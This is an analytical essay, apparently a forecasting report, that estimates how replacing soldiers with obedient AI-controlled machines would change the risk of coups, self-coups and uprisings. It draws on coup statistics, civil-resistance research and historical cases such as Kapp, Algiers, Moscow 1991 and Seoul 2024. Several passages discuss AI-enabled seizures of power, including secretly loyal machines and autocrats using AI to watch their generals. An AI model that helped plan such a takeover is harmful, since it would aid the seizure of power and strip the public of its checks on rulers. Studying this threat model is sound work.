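Plotters who stand to lose nine times as much as they could gain would need a chance of success above 90%. Those who already expect to be arrested lose little more by trying, and might accept a 20% chance. *Electoral Reversals* uses a related model that also counts the payoff from doing nothing, so an officer who is comfortable under the current government needs better odds.

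Zhu assumes that B and C are roughly equal, since both are enormous and impossible to measure. Plotters then need at least an even chance of success, and Zhu notes that the observed success rate, 49.9%, is close to that threshold. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because if every plotter waited for at least an even chance and judged it correctly, some would have had much better odds and the average would be clearly above 50%. Venezuela has had 13 coup attempts since 1950 and none succeeded, so some plotters either misjudge their chances or accept bad ones.

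Zhu's figures for different kinds of government are more informative:

| Government | Coup attempts per 100 country-years | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Military regime | 17.2 | 48.2% |
| Personalist regime | 7.7 | 44.2% |
| Dominant-party regime | 3.2 | 53.7% |
| Monarchy | 2.4 | 56.0% |
| Democracy | 2.3 | 51.6% |

The rate of coup attempts varies more than sevenfold, while the share that succeed stays between 44% and 56%. Differences in the risk of a successful coup therefore come almost entirely from the number of attempts. Deterrence would produce this pattern, because plotters in well-defended states would wait for rare opportunities, and those who acted would have similar odds everywhere. But the pattern would also appear if military regimes had more officers who wanted to rule.

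To examine this selection, Zhu fits two linked probit models to 9,606 country-years from 1950 to 2019, one for whether a coup is attempted and one for whether the attempt succeeds. In a probit model, each factor adds to a score that the normal distribution converts into a probability. Compared with rule by a dominant party, military rule adds 0.631 to the score for an attempt, which would raise a 3% yearly chance to about 10.6%. When Zhu also accounts for the time since the last coup, military rule adds 0.302, which would raise 3% to 5.7%. In that version, none of the factors has a statistically significant effect on whether an attempt succeeds.

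Zhu interprets these results as evidence that plotters are more likely to attempt a coup when they expect it to succeed. The model does not test this directly, because it has no measure of what plotters expected. The closest it comes is the estimated correlation between unmeasured influences on attempts and unmeasured influences on success, which should be positive if plotters know things about their chances that researchers do not. The correlation is 0.90 in one version of the model and 0.39 in the other, where it is only marginally significant. Zhu's discussion gives a third value, 0.71, and describes it as insignificant. The positive sign is consistent with deterrence, but the estimates vary too much to show what share of attempts deterrence prevents.

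For self-coups, Zhu uses a rare-events logit model to analyse leaders' attempts to overstay across 9,434 country-years between 1945 and 2018. Compared with dominant-party regimes, the odds of an attempt are 4.87 times as high in presidential democracies and 2.08 times as high in personalist regimes. The 4.87 ratio is for countries with the same democracy score, but few dominant-party regimes score as high as a typical presidential democracy. Without adjustment, attempts were twice as common in presidential democracies (1.6% of country-years) as in dominant-party regimes (0.8%).

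The democracy score is a more useful guide to the power of constraints. It runs from −10 to 10 and reflects, among other things, the limits on executive authority. Each extra point is associated with 9% lower odds of an attempt, so the odds at the bottom of the scale are about 6.6 times those at the top. If every attempt at the bottom also succeeded, the hazard there would be about 8.6 times as high as at the top. This is an association across countries, not a measured effect of refusal. Autocrats also depend on people who can refuse, so the bottom of the scale does not represent a state without any refusal. The score still shows roughly how much attempts vary across the whole range of institutions that political scientists have observed, and that variation is well below a factor of 20.

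### Coups as coordination among officers

In these models, plotters observe their probability of success. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* explains where that probability comes from. Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, summarises the theory in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Few soldiers want to kill civilians or other soldiers from their own country, and nobody wants to end up on the losing side. Each officer therefore tries to join the side he or she expects other officers to support. A government that everyone dislikes can survive because each officer expects the rest to defend it.

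Plotters win by changing that expectation. They seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. They occupy well-known buildings to make the announcement look true, and it becomes more credible when nobody objects. Sometimes they call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has already agreed. An officer who disagrees sees nobody else protest and stays quiet too.

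Singh's evidence comes from some 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups, mainly in Ghana, and from a dataset of 471 attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. The interviews let him reconstruct what officers believed when they chose a side, which newspaper-based datasets cannot show. The theory also explains why coups led from the top of the military hierarchy succeed much more often than those from the lower and middle ranks, since generals can reach other officers by calling a meeting, while sergeants have to capture a radio station. However, participants were describing their motives years later, and it is more comfortable to say that "everyone was joining" than to admit to ambition or fear.

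If Singh is right, the number of soldiers who would prefer to refuse is a poor guide to how many will. Davidson argues that a tenth of an army can be enough for a coup if the rest do not know that they agree with one another. The same uncertainty can stop a plot from forming. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* starts from the expectation that when rulers split their forces, soldiers find it harder to coordinate and so to organise a plot.

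Obedient machines would change this in ways that depend on their instructions. A radio broadcast cannot bluff a machine that accepts only authenticated orders, so officers without command access would lose their best tactic. Anyone with that access would no longer have to persuade anybody. The probability of success, which is now near one half for plotters in general, could then be close to 0 for those without access and close to 1 for those with it.

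Machines that stand down in a crisis would offer little protection against a coup. In the interview, Davidson suggests that a plotter could succeed if 10% of the machines were secretly loyal and the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional dispute. To replace the check soldiers now provide, the 90% would have to resist actively, and many designers would hesitate to build a weapon that intervenes in politics on its own judgement.

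Refusal can continue after a coup has succeeded. AXRP's interview describes a case in Ghana where military rulers eventually returned power to a more democratic government because discontent had spread through so much of society. A junta that could rely on AI instead of people might last longer. A multiplier on the coup hazard would not capture this effect because it covers only how often seizures happen.

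### Defecting soldiers and the "46 times" figure

The best-known number for the effect of refusal comes from research on protest. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to end a regime, expel an occupier or win independence. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth also wrote that defections by security forces make nonviolent campaigns "forty-six times more likely to succeed". That figure is about whether campaigns succeed, so it can't be used directly as a multiplier for the risk of an uprising.

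The figure of 46.51 is a kind of odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities, although the table labels it a "relative risk ratio". It comes from a multinomial logit model, which estimates how each factor affects the chances of success, limited success and failure. For each group of campaigns, the model divides the probability of success by the probability of failure. The figure is the ratio between the two groups' results after adjusting for other factors.

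The article's own percentages show that the ratio of probabilities must be much smaller. Of every 100 nonviolent campaigns, 53 succeeded. Large-scale defections occurred in 52% of the successes, so about 28 campaigns succeeded with defections and 25 without. The ratio is largest if no campaign with defections failed. In that case, all 28 campaigns with defections succeeded, compared with 25 of the 72 without, or 35%. Even then, success was less than three times as likely with defections as without.

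An odds ratio of 46 is compatible with this. If we ignore limited successes, a 35% probability of success corresponds to odds of 0.53. Multiplying those odds by 46.5 gives about 25, which is a probability of 96%, or 2.8 times 35%.

The estimate of 46.51 is also fragile. It comes from a model that uses 94 campaigns to estimate 18 effects, those of nine factors on each of two outcomes. When nearly every campaign with defections succeeds, moving one or two failures into that group can change the odds ratio drastically. In another model, which covers 234 violent and nonviolent campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, the corresponding estimate is 4.44. Among violent campaigns alone, it is 2.10 and not statistically significant.

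There are good reasons to think that success also causes some defections. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to the end of each campaign, so soldiers who changed sides when the ruler was already leaving count the same as soldiers who changed sides a month earlier and made him leave. Singh's theory predicts such late defections, since it holds that soldiers try to join the winner. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish causality because it does not track the order of events.

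Crowd size could also produce both results. Chenoweth and Stephan (2016) report that nonviolent campaigns attract about 11 times as many participants as armed uprisings on average, and they attribute major shifts of power within a regime to mass participation. A huge crowd may persuade soldiers to defect and separately frighten ministers into resigning, so the ministers might have resigned even without the defections. The data also omit many small campaigns that the police crushed early, which raises the apparent success rate.

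Later research supports the general connection but does not establish its size. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) finds that a campaign's chances of success rise substantially when security forces defect. It counts soldiers as defecting if they stay at their posts but do not carry out orders to repress. It also finds that nonviolent tactics make defection much more likely. The 2008 article found only a weak effect of such tactics on defection, equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.5, which was not statistically significant.

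For AI replacement, the useful figure is the share of successful nonviolent campaigns that had defections, which was 52%. If all the successful campaigns with defections would have failed against obedient machines and the others would still have succeeded, the success rate would fall from 53% to 25%. With the same number of campaigns, that would multiply the hazard of a successful uprising by 0.48. The true multiplier could be lower. The measure of defection excludes civil servants, and in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe, regimes lost the loyalty of civilians or officials without large-scale defections by their forces. Some rulers also gave way because they feared that their soldiers would refuse, and people who expected machines to fire might never protest. But the multiplier could be closer to 1 if many soldiers defected only after the ruler had lost.

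### Four seizures that met refusal

The four cases below show what refusal did in particular crises, which averages cannot show. They also show whose orders machines would have had to follow to change the result. These cases are well known because people refused, so they can't be used to estimate how often refusal matters.

#### Berlin, March 1920

In the Kapp Putsch, a right-wing naval brigade marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant and politician, as chancellor. The defence minister wanted the army to fight, but General Hans von Seeckt and most of his colleagues would not order German troops to fire on other German troops. Their refusal helped the plotters, and the government fled. But Kapp gave up after four days because millions of workers joined a general strike, officials in the ministries would not carry out his instructions, and the central bank would not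 give him money.

Machines that obeyed the elected government would probably have stopped the brigade on the first morning. Kapp already had enough armed force to hold the capital, so machines on his side would have helped him much only if they could also have run the ministries, the bank and the railways. Of the four cases, this one gives the clearest reason to treat replacing officials and workers as a separate question from replacing troops.

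#### Algiers, April 1961

Four retired French generals seized Algiers with the support of elite paratroopers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from accepting Algerian independence. On the second evening de Gaulle spoke on radio and television and forbade soldiers to obey the generals. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many disobeyed or obstructed officers who supported the coup. Some air force crews flew their transport planes to France, which made it harder for the generals to land troops there. The coup collapsed within days.

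The broadcast worked as Singh describes, because each conscript who heard it knew that the others were listening too. Obedient machines controlled from Paris would have made the coup nearly impossible, since the generals no longer held any command. If the machines had been controlled from headquarters in Algiers, which the rebels captured, the rebels could have taken control of them, and there would have been no conscripts to listen to de Gaulle. The outcome would have depended on whether Paris could cancel the local commander's access in time.

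#### Moscow, August 1991

The plotters who detained Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service. They put tanks on the streets but failed to make their victory look certain. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, denounced them from the top of a tank, and state television showed the speech that evening. Some army units moved to protect the parliament building where he was working. When the plotters planned an assault on the building, commanders and members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit balked, and the defence minister soon withdrew the troops.

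Obedient machines would probably have changed this result. The people who wanted the assault led the forces that would have carried it out, so machines that followed the ministry's chain of command would have attacked. The plotters might still have struggled to govern a collapsing economy and 15 restless republics, but they would very likely have held Moscow for seven days, and the coup would have counted as successful in the dataset. Machines under Gorbachev's personal control would have been useless to the plotters unless they could force him to give the order.

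#### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. OpEdNews' *The Coup This Time* (2026) credits the protesters who gathered immediately and the legislators who voted the decree down. The soldiers' restraint also mattered. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out. Yoon denied giving the order, and the commander did not carry it out. Another officer testified that he had told reinforcements to wait instead of crossing the bridge to the Assembly. Staff blocked the corridors with furniture, and at about one in the morning 190 legislators voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about three hours later.

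Of the four cases, this is the one in which obedient machines would most plausibly have turned failure into success, because Yoon was the lawful commander-in-chief and would not have needed to capture a headquarters or steal access codes. Machines could have cleared the chamber well before the vote, and barricades of office furniture would not have delayed them for long. Yoon would still have faced mass protests, a hostile legislature and courts that might have ruled against him, so clearing the chamber would not have guaranteed him control of the country.

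Machines that followed the law might have protected the Assembly. South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or comparable emergency, but requires him to lift it when a majority of the legislature demands it. The machines would have had to decide within about two and a half hours, before any such vote, that their commander-in-chief's order to clear the building was illegal, the same decision faced by the officers who held back that night.

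## Military defeat and the loss of foreign backing as benchmarks

Forecasters can judge a multiplier of 5 or 20 by comparing it with the effects of past shocks that brought rulers down. Defeat in war is one of the few with a usable estimate. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) covers 2,130 leaders in 164 countries from 1919 to 2003, with 10,938 records, one for each calendar year a leader held power.

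The study sorts leaders' departures by whether they followed the country's own rules. In a regular removal, the leader retires, reaches a term limit or loses an election, and 1,319 leaders left this way. An irregular removal breaks the rules, nearly always through force or the threat of it. The 477 irregular removals include coups, popular revolts, assassinations and defeats in civil war. Foreign armies carried out 43 of them.

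Each type of removal has its own Cox model. A leader who loses an election drops out of the irregular model on that date and is counted as not having been overthrown up to then. This is valid only if the two risks are independent, and Goemans's tests supported that assumption. When he tried to separate domestic from foreign irregular removals, one of his two tests failed, so he kept them together.

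Leaders have good reason to care how they leave office. Of those who left irregularly, 80% faced exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 8% of those who left by the rules.

### How much a lost war raises the hazard

These are the estimates for irregular removal, with multipliers and intervals calculated from the published coefficients:

| Factor | Coefficient (standard error) | Multiplier | 95% interval |
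|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat in a war | 2.096 (0.340) | 8.1 | 4.2 to 15.8 |
| Defeat in a crisis short of war | 0.889 (0.313) | 2.4 | 1.3 to 4.5 |
| Having started the conflict | −1.053 (0.350) | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.69 |
| Having been the target | 0.222 (0.236) | 1.2 | 0.8 to 2.0 |

The article finds that defeat in war increases the hazard of irregular removal. One sentence says that it decreases the hazard, but this is a slip, because the coefficient is positive and the rest of the text describes a higher risk.

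Defeat had no clear effect on regular removal (multiplier 0.59, interval 0.2 to 1.6). When Goemans combined all departures in one model, defeat multiplied the hazard of losing office by only 2.0, so a study that did not separate the types of departure would have missed most of the effect.

The multiplier of 8.1 does not compare a leader who lost a war with one who stayed at peace. Every leader who loses a war also had a role in it, and the model has a separate term for each role. To compare a leader who started and lost a war with one at peace, a forecaster has to add the two coefficients:

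exp(2.096 − 1.053) = exp(1.043) = 2.84

Such a leader therefore faces about 2.8 times the peacetime hazard in the first year. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval is about 1.1 to 7.4. For a leader who was attacked and lost, the multiple is about 10 by the same calculation, or about 8 without the target term, which is not statistically significant.

Starting a war may protect a leader because it sends potential plotters to the front. Goemans's main example is Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania in 1978, though Amin lost the war and his office. Amin had begun to purge his inner circle, and two regiments revolted after his second-in-command was hurt in a suspicious car accident. The survivors fled across the border, and Amin sent soldiers after them. Tanzanian troops who retook the area found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where no Tanzanian forces had fought,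 and concluded that the dead were executed mutineers.

The article's survival table, which covers leaders who themselves came to power irregularly, provides a check on the figure of 2.8. In a mixed regime, which combines democratic and autocratic features, such a leader has an 85.2% chance of avoiding irregular removal for a year if at peace, and a 62.9% chance after starting and losing a war. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, 0.160 and 0.464, are the hazards accumulated over the year. Their ratio is 2.9, close to the 2.84 from the coefficients.

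| Regime | Irregular removal within a year, at peace | After starting and losing a war | Ratio of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 3.3% | 9.3% | 2.9 |
| Presidential democracy | 5.6% | 15.3% | 2.9 |
| Autocracy | 8.9% | 23.5% | 2.9 |
| Mixed regime | 14.8% | 37.1% | 2.9 |
| Transitional regime | 16.3% | 40.2% | 2.9 |

The ratios match because the model gives every type of regime the same multiplier. They are not evidence that defeat really has the same effect everywhere. The absolute risks differ a great deal, and a lost war still leaves a parliamentary leader about as safe as an autocrat at peace. (The article's text at one point gives the figures for irregular entrants in mixed regimes as if they were for regular ones, so the table is the better guide.)

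#### How long the effect lasts

The effect of defeat also shrinks from year to year. Goemans divides the defeat variable by the number of years since the outcome, so it equals 1 in the first year, a half in the second and a third in the third. Because the coefficient sits inside an exponential, the multiplier falls quickly:

| Year | Value of the defeat variable | Multiplier from defeat |
|---|---|---|
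| 1 | 1 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The coding assumes this decline. The model estimates how fast the effect of having come to power irregularly fades, but for defeat it estimates only the size of the effect, and the way it fades is fixed in advance. If the danger stays high for two years and then disappears, the multiplier of 8.1 for the first year is too high and the 2.9 for the second is too low.

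For a ten-year forecast, how quickly the effect fades matters more than how large it is in the first year. If the same curve continues to year ten, the multiplier averages 2.3 over the decade. In the illustrative country with a baseline hazard of 0.05% a year, a lost war at the start of the decade would raise the ten-year probability from 0.50% to 1.1%. A constant multiplier of 8.1 would raise it to 4.0%. Even 1.1% is on the high side, because it assumes that the defeated leader stays in power for the whole decade, and a successor who had no part in the war would not face the added risk.

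Part of the 8.1 multiplier also comes from foreign armies, which sometimes remove the leaders they defeat. Foreign armies carried out only 9% of irregular removals, but most of those probably followed a lost war, so their share of removals after defeat could be larger. The multiplier for a coup or revolt by the country's own people is therefore probably below 8.

### Which leaders pay for losing

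Researchers disagree about whether defeat endangers democratic leaders. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans (2010) model leaders who bargain to avoid war. In their model, leaders concede more readily when the outcome has little effect on their tenure and when losing office brings little punishment. Debs and Goemans report that democratic leaders' tenure depends relatively little on how a war turns out, and use this to explain why democracies rarely fight one another.

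Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, argue that earlier research overlooked whether people hold the leader responsible for the war and whether institutions make the leader easy to remove. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, had defined a culpable leader as one who was in office when the war began, or who took over during it and had political ties to a leader who was. Accounting for both factors, Croco and Weeks find that war outcomes affect the tenures of culpable democratic leaders and of culpable autocrats who are vulnerable to removal. The outcome makes no difference to the tenures of autocrats who are hard to remove, whether or not they started the war.

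Some of the disagreement comes from what each study measures, because defeat can greatly raise the risk of a coup in a democracy while barely changing how long leaders stay in office. Suppose defeat multiplies a prime minister's hazard of irregular removal by 2.4 on average over five years, as Goemans's survival table implies for a leader who starts and loses a war. For a parliamentary leader who came to power by the rules, the five-year risk of irregular removal would rise from about 5% to 12%. Elections remove far more parliamentary leaders than that in five years, so the effect on average time in office would be small.

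This cannot explain everything, because voters who punish a prime minister for a lost war do so through regular removal, and Goemans found no increase in regular removals. One possible reason is that his model has a term for leaders who inherited a conflict but estimates the same effect of defeat for all losing leaders, whether culpable or not. If voters punish only culpable leaders, that estimate would understate the effect on them. His interval for regular removal reaches 1.6, so it does not rule out a moderate effect.

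The studies by Chiozza and Goemans fall between these positions. Their 2004 study found that victory in war did not significantly lengthen leaders' overall time in office. Their 2011 book argues that leaders who fear forcible removal have more reason to start a conflict. The 2008 article makes the same argument and adds that if threatened leaders pick the wars most likely to save them, its own estimates will overstate how much starting a war protects a leader and understate how much losing one hurts. The true multiplier for defeat could then be higher than 8.

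The result about hard-to-remove autocrats is the most useful of these for a forecaster. An average multiplier can combine a large effect on vulnerable rulers with no effect on the rest, and even a shock as large as a lost war may barely change an entrenched ruler's risk of removal.

### What a foreign patron did for dictators

During the Cold War, dozens of autocrats relied on weapons, money and advisers from a great power. Adam Casey's article *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), which covers all autocratic client regimes from 1946 to 2010, found that Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of regime collapse, but sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain was not associated with survival.

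In Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), an interview about his later book, Casey says that autocrats with a Western patron lasted about as many years as those with no patron. That corresponds to a multiplier close to 1. He also says that the armed forces never ousted any of the Soviet-backed regimes, while coups against American-backed ones were common.

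A count of zero coups does not prove that the risk was zero, and how much it proves depends on how long the regimes were exposed. Comecon, the Soviet economic bloc, had nine members in the 1980s besides the Soviet Union: Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, Poland, Romania and Vietnam. Between 1950 and 1988 they spent about 340 country-years under communist rule without a successful military coup. (General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who imposed martial law in Poland in 1981, already led the ruling party.)

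Zhu's figures for dominant-party regimes imply about 1.7 successful coups per 100 country-years. At that rate, the nine countries would have had about six, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. If no events occur in n country-years, the upper end of a 95% interval for the annual rate is roughly 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one event more than 95% of the time. Here that limit is 0.9% a year, about half the rate for dominant-party regimes. Soviet backing therefore probably multiplied coup risk by less than 0.5, and the multiplier may have been far lower. The comparison does not separate the effect of Soviet help from that of other features of communist rule, such as a disciplined party.

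#### Why the same kind of aid had different effects

Casey's explanation is that each superpower modelled its clients' armies on its own. American advisers wanted a professional, autonomous army that stayed out of politics. In a fragile dictatorship, this created a powerful organisation with few ties to the ruler. The Soviet Union instead helped its clients subordinate the army to the ruling party, as it had at home with political officers and secret police inside military units.

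South Vietnam shows that the American approach could leave a leader exposed to a coup. From the mid-1950s, American advisers built up the army, while President Ngô Đình Diệm put political allies in top commands, set up overlapping intelligence agencies and created a paramilitary civil guard outside the army. The advisers thought his measures were irrational because they made the army worse at fighting. But in November 1960, American-trained paratroopers nearly overthrew him. According to Democracy Paradox's interview, Diệm telephoned the American embassy and did not get the clear support he expected. The civil guard held off the attack until loyal troops arrived.

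Diệm then purged the army further. In 1963 another group of officers overthrew and killed him, this time with American support, and about half a dozen more changes of government followed over the next few years.

This contrast matters for AI because it separates the effect of having more force from the effect of controlling it. American aid gave rulers more force without making it more obedient, and on average they became no safer. Soviet aid came with a system for watching the people who held the weapons, and the coups stopped. A ruler who buys drones but leaves them under the generals' command resembles an American client, while one who uses AI to monitor the generals, or commands the machines directly, resembles a Soviet client. The Soviet record is probably the closest historical parallel to an autocrat with obedient armed forces, and it supports the claim that such forces would lower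 the hazard of a coup.

The parallel has an important weakness because Soviet clients kept their officers and conscripts. Their regimes depended on people to watch other people, and the Soviet army backed this system in Eastern Europe.

### What happened when backing was withdrawn

A multiplier of 1 for Western sponsorship does not imply that losing a Western sponsor is harmless. A regime that loses its patron may have an army it cannot supply and enemies who have waited for that loss, whereas one that never had a patron has learned to survive without it.

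The evidence on losing a patron consists mostly of cases. Miller's *Shock to the System* examines 139 transitions to democracy and identifies defeat in war and the withdrawal of an autocratic hegemon, such as the Soviet Union, as among the shocks that often came first. Studying transitions in depth can show how a shock opened the way for the opposition, but to estimate a multiplier, a forecaster also needs data on the regimes that survived the same shocks.

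The Comecon countries are a rough sample that includes regimes that survived, because the membership was fixed before anyone knew which would fall. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would no longer rescue communist governments, as they had in Hungary in 1956. By the end of 1990, seven of the nine regimes had given up one-party rule. Cuba and Vietnam still have it today.

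If seven of nine regimes fall in two years, the hazard is −ln(2/9)/2, or about 75% a year. Since both survivors also lasted through 1993, a five-year window gives about 30% a year. No breakdown before 1989 had lasted, so by the same 3/n rule the earlier hazard was probably no higher than 0.9% a year. The multiplier would then be at least 80 over two years, or at least 30 over five.

These numbers are far larger than anything in Goemans's results, and forecasters should be very cautious with them. The nine cases are closer to one event than to nine independent ones, because crowds in Prague and Bucharest had watched on television as the Berlin Wall opened. Soviet withdrawal also came when several of the regimes had heavy debts and stagnant economies, and Gorbachev's reforms had encouraged their critics. The multiplier also covers every kind of authoritarian breakdown, and in most of the seven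 countries the army did not stage a coup.

Even so, the episode shows that a political change can multiply a hazard by 20. It suggests that an increase this large requires removing a force that had been preventing almost every breakdown. A multiplier of 30 means that the Soviet guarantee had stopped or deterred about 97% of the breakdowns that would otherwise have happened.

Cuba and Vietnam also show that a regime can survive the loss of its patron. Both regimes came out of violent revolutions, which tend to leave behind a cohesive party and loyal security forces, and neither had relied on Soviet troops to control its population.

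Withdrawals elsewhere ended in different ways:

| Client | What the patron withdrew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| South Vietnam | American troops left in March 1973, and Congress cut aid in 1974 | North Vietnam's army took Saigon in April 1975 |
| Guatemala | American military aid ended in 1977 in a dispute over human rights | Generals ruled until 1986, with coups among them in 1982 and 1983 |
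| Afghanistan under Mohammad Najibullah | Soviet troops left in February 1989, and aid ended in January 1992 | Najibullah lost power in April 1992 |
| Ethiopia under Mengistu Haile Mariam | The Soviet Union wound down military aid around 1990 | Mengistu fled in May 1991 as rebels approached the capital |
| Afghan republic | The United States and its allies pulled out their troops in the summer of 2021 | The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August |

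Najibullah's government in Afghanistan lasted more than three years after Soviet troops left, and it defeated a coup attempt by his defence minister in 1990. It fell within about four months of the end of Soviet money and supplies. In this case at least, the army could manage without foreign troops as long as it had foreign fuel, weapons and pay.

Four of these five governments fell to rebels or an invading army. In Afghanistan, Ethiopia and South Vietnam, the patron's departure mainly changed who was winning a war, so the cases provide little evidence about coups. Patrons also often leave because they think the client is failing, in which case the withdrawal is partly a symptom of the coming collapse. And because the collapses in Saigon and Kabul are famous, while few people outside Guatemala remember the aid dispute of 1977, a list of well-known cases will make withdrawal look more dangerous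 than it is.

A smaller change in backing can affect the risk of a coup even when most aid continues. In October 1963 the United States suspended some of its economic aid to South Vietnam, and the generals plotting against Diệm took this as encouragement. They launched their coup on 1 November. The army had nearly the same weapons as before, but the generals had changed their estimate of how Washington would respond.

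### How these shocks compare with AI replacement

Military defeat and the loss of foreign backing both weaken a sitting ruler, whereas AI replacement probably strengthens an established autocrat. The multiplier of 8 is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a coup against such an autocrat. It is a more reasonable comparison for a weak ruler whose generals control the machines, because AI replacement then also shifts power towards the plotters. Neither shock is a close match for self-coups, because the data on defeat cover only how often leaders lose office.

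Military defeat and the loss of foreign backing are also public. Goemans argues that the worse a defeat is, the more people agree that the leader is incompetent, and the more confident each of them can be that others will join an attempt at removal. Singh describes the same coordination among officers during a coup. Buying more robots every year does not create a comparable moment, and officers may not know how many of their colleagues see it as an opportunity. For this reason, AI replacement should have a smaller effect on attempts than a lost war does, at least until someone uses the machines successfully and others notice.

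Defeat threatens officers' careers, however, and AI replacement could do the same. After a lost war, the military is often reorganised and the victor may limit its size. Goemans suggests that some officers stage coups to prevent this. Generals who learn that a ruler plans to replace their troops have a similar reason to act, and they must do so while they still have troops. The risk of a coup against an autocrat could therefore rise during the transition, even if it is lower afterwards. Diệm's paramilitary force and purges had a purpose similar to that of replacing troops, and his officers moved against him twice in three years.

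Making every coup attempt succeed would only double the hazard. To reach the multiplier of 8 seen after military defeat, attempts would also have to become about four times as frequent. That is plausible after a lost war, because officers have new grievances and expect popular support. A forecaster who assigns AI replacement a multiplier of 8 for officers' coups needs to explain what would cause a similar increase in attempts.

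However, the effect of a defeat is mostly gone after a few years under Goemans's coding, while machines that have replaced soldiers stay in service, and their number may grow. The defeat effect averages 2.3 over ten years, so a lasting AI multiplier of 2.3 would add as much risk over the decade as a lost war. Comparing a permanent AI multiplier with the first-year defeat figure of 8 therefore understates the relative effect of AI.

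For popular uprisings, the most relevant evidence is probably Eastern Europe's loss of Soviet military backing, with the effect reversed. Soviet troops did not sympathise with local crowds or depend on local officers, and communist rule became fragile once they would no longer intervene. An autocrat with obedient machines would gain a similar force. If the Comecon figures are even roughly right, the hazard of an uprising could fall by a large factor, perhaps ten or more. That estimate rests on a single episode, which is too little evidence to establish the number, and an autocrat whose own soldiers already fire on crowds would gain much less.

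Machines could also make a government dependent on a patron in a new way. Casey says in the Democracy Paradox interview that the Afghan army was too complicated and too much like the American one. Foreign contractors maintained its aircraft, and those contractors left with the troops. A government that buys its AI systems abroad would need chips, software updates and repairs from a supplier that another state can pressure. That supplier might be able to disable an automated force in a day, whereas conscripts with rifles can keep fighting for months after a patron leaves.

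## Income level and income collapse as benchmarks

Poor countries have more coups than rich ones, and countries whose incomes have just fallen seem to have more than countries whose incomes are growing. The evidence for these two claims is different, though forecasters often merge them into one claim about hard times. Researchers estimate the effect of being poor by comparing countries like Burundi and Norway, which differ in much besides income. They estimate the effect of becoming poorer from what happens in the year or so after a recession, treating the recession as a shock, like a lost war.

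### How much safer rich countries are

The best-known figure comes from *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990), which studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the wealthiest. The Globalist, summarising a study that introduced the idea of a "coup trap", reports that each doubling of income per person cut the probability of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region. At those rates, a 21-fold difference in coup risk corresponds to between two and a half and six doublings of income.

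*Political Fragility*, a newer working paper from the International Monetary Fund (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), gives a smaller ratio. It puts the probability of at least one coup at 28% for the poorest fifth of countries and under 5% for the richest fifth, which implies a hazard ratio of at least 6.4. It also finds that extra income stops mattering above about $2,500 per person (adjusted for price differences between countries). Almost all of the protection therefore comes from escaping severe poverty, and the ratio of 21 is of little use for comparing Portugal with Switzerland.

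Democratic breakdown shows an even steeper gradient. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, followed 224 regimes in 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990. The table merges some of their income bands:

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Democracies that fell, per year | Dictatorships that became democracies, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 12.5% (9 in 72 years) | 0.7% (6 in 915) |
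| 1,001 to 2,000 | 5.7% (14 in 245) | 2.5% (18 in 727) |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 3.6% (12 in 334) | 2.3% (11 in 476) |
| 4,001 to 6,000 | 1.4% (3 in 220) | 5.5% (11 in 200) |
| Above 6,000 | 0.1% (1 in 740) | 4.8% (3 in 62) |

The poorest democracies fell about 90 times as often as the richest, but only one democracy in the richest income band fell, so the true ratio could easily be nearer 20.

Dictatorships with higher incomes break down more often, at least up to about $6,000. (The last column leaves out coups in which one dictator replaced another.) A forecaster who applied a "low income" multiplier from democracies to autocracies would therefore get the direction wrong.

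Przeworski and Limongi suggest that seizing power is less worthwhile in a rich country, because people who already live well gain less from taking everything, and a fight over the dictatorship destroys capital that takes longer to rebuild. They admit this explanation is hard to prove. The effect of income remains when they control for education, so education does not explain it.

### Whether the income threshold has held

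The only democracy in the top band to collapse was Argentina's, after its income reached $6,055 in 1975. Above that level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years and none collapsed. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that democracies that rich could be expected to last forever.

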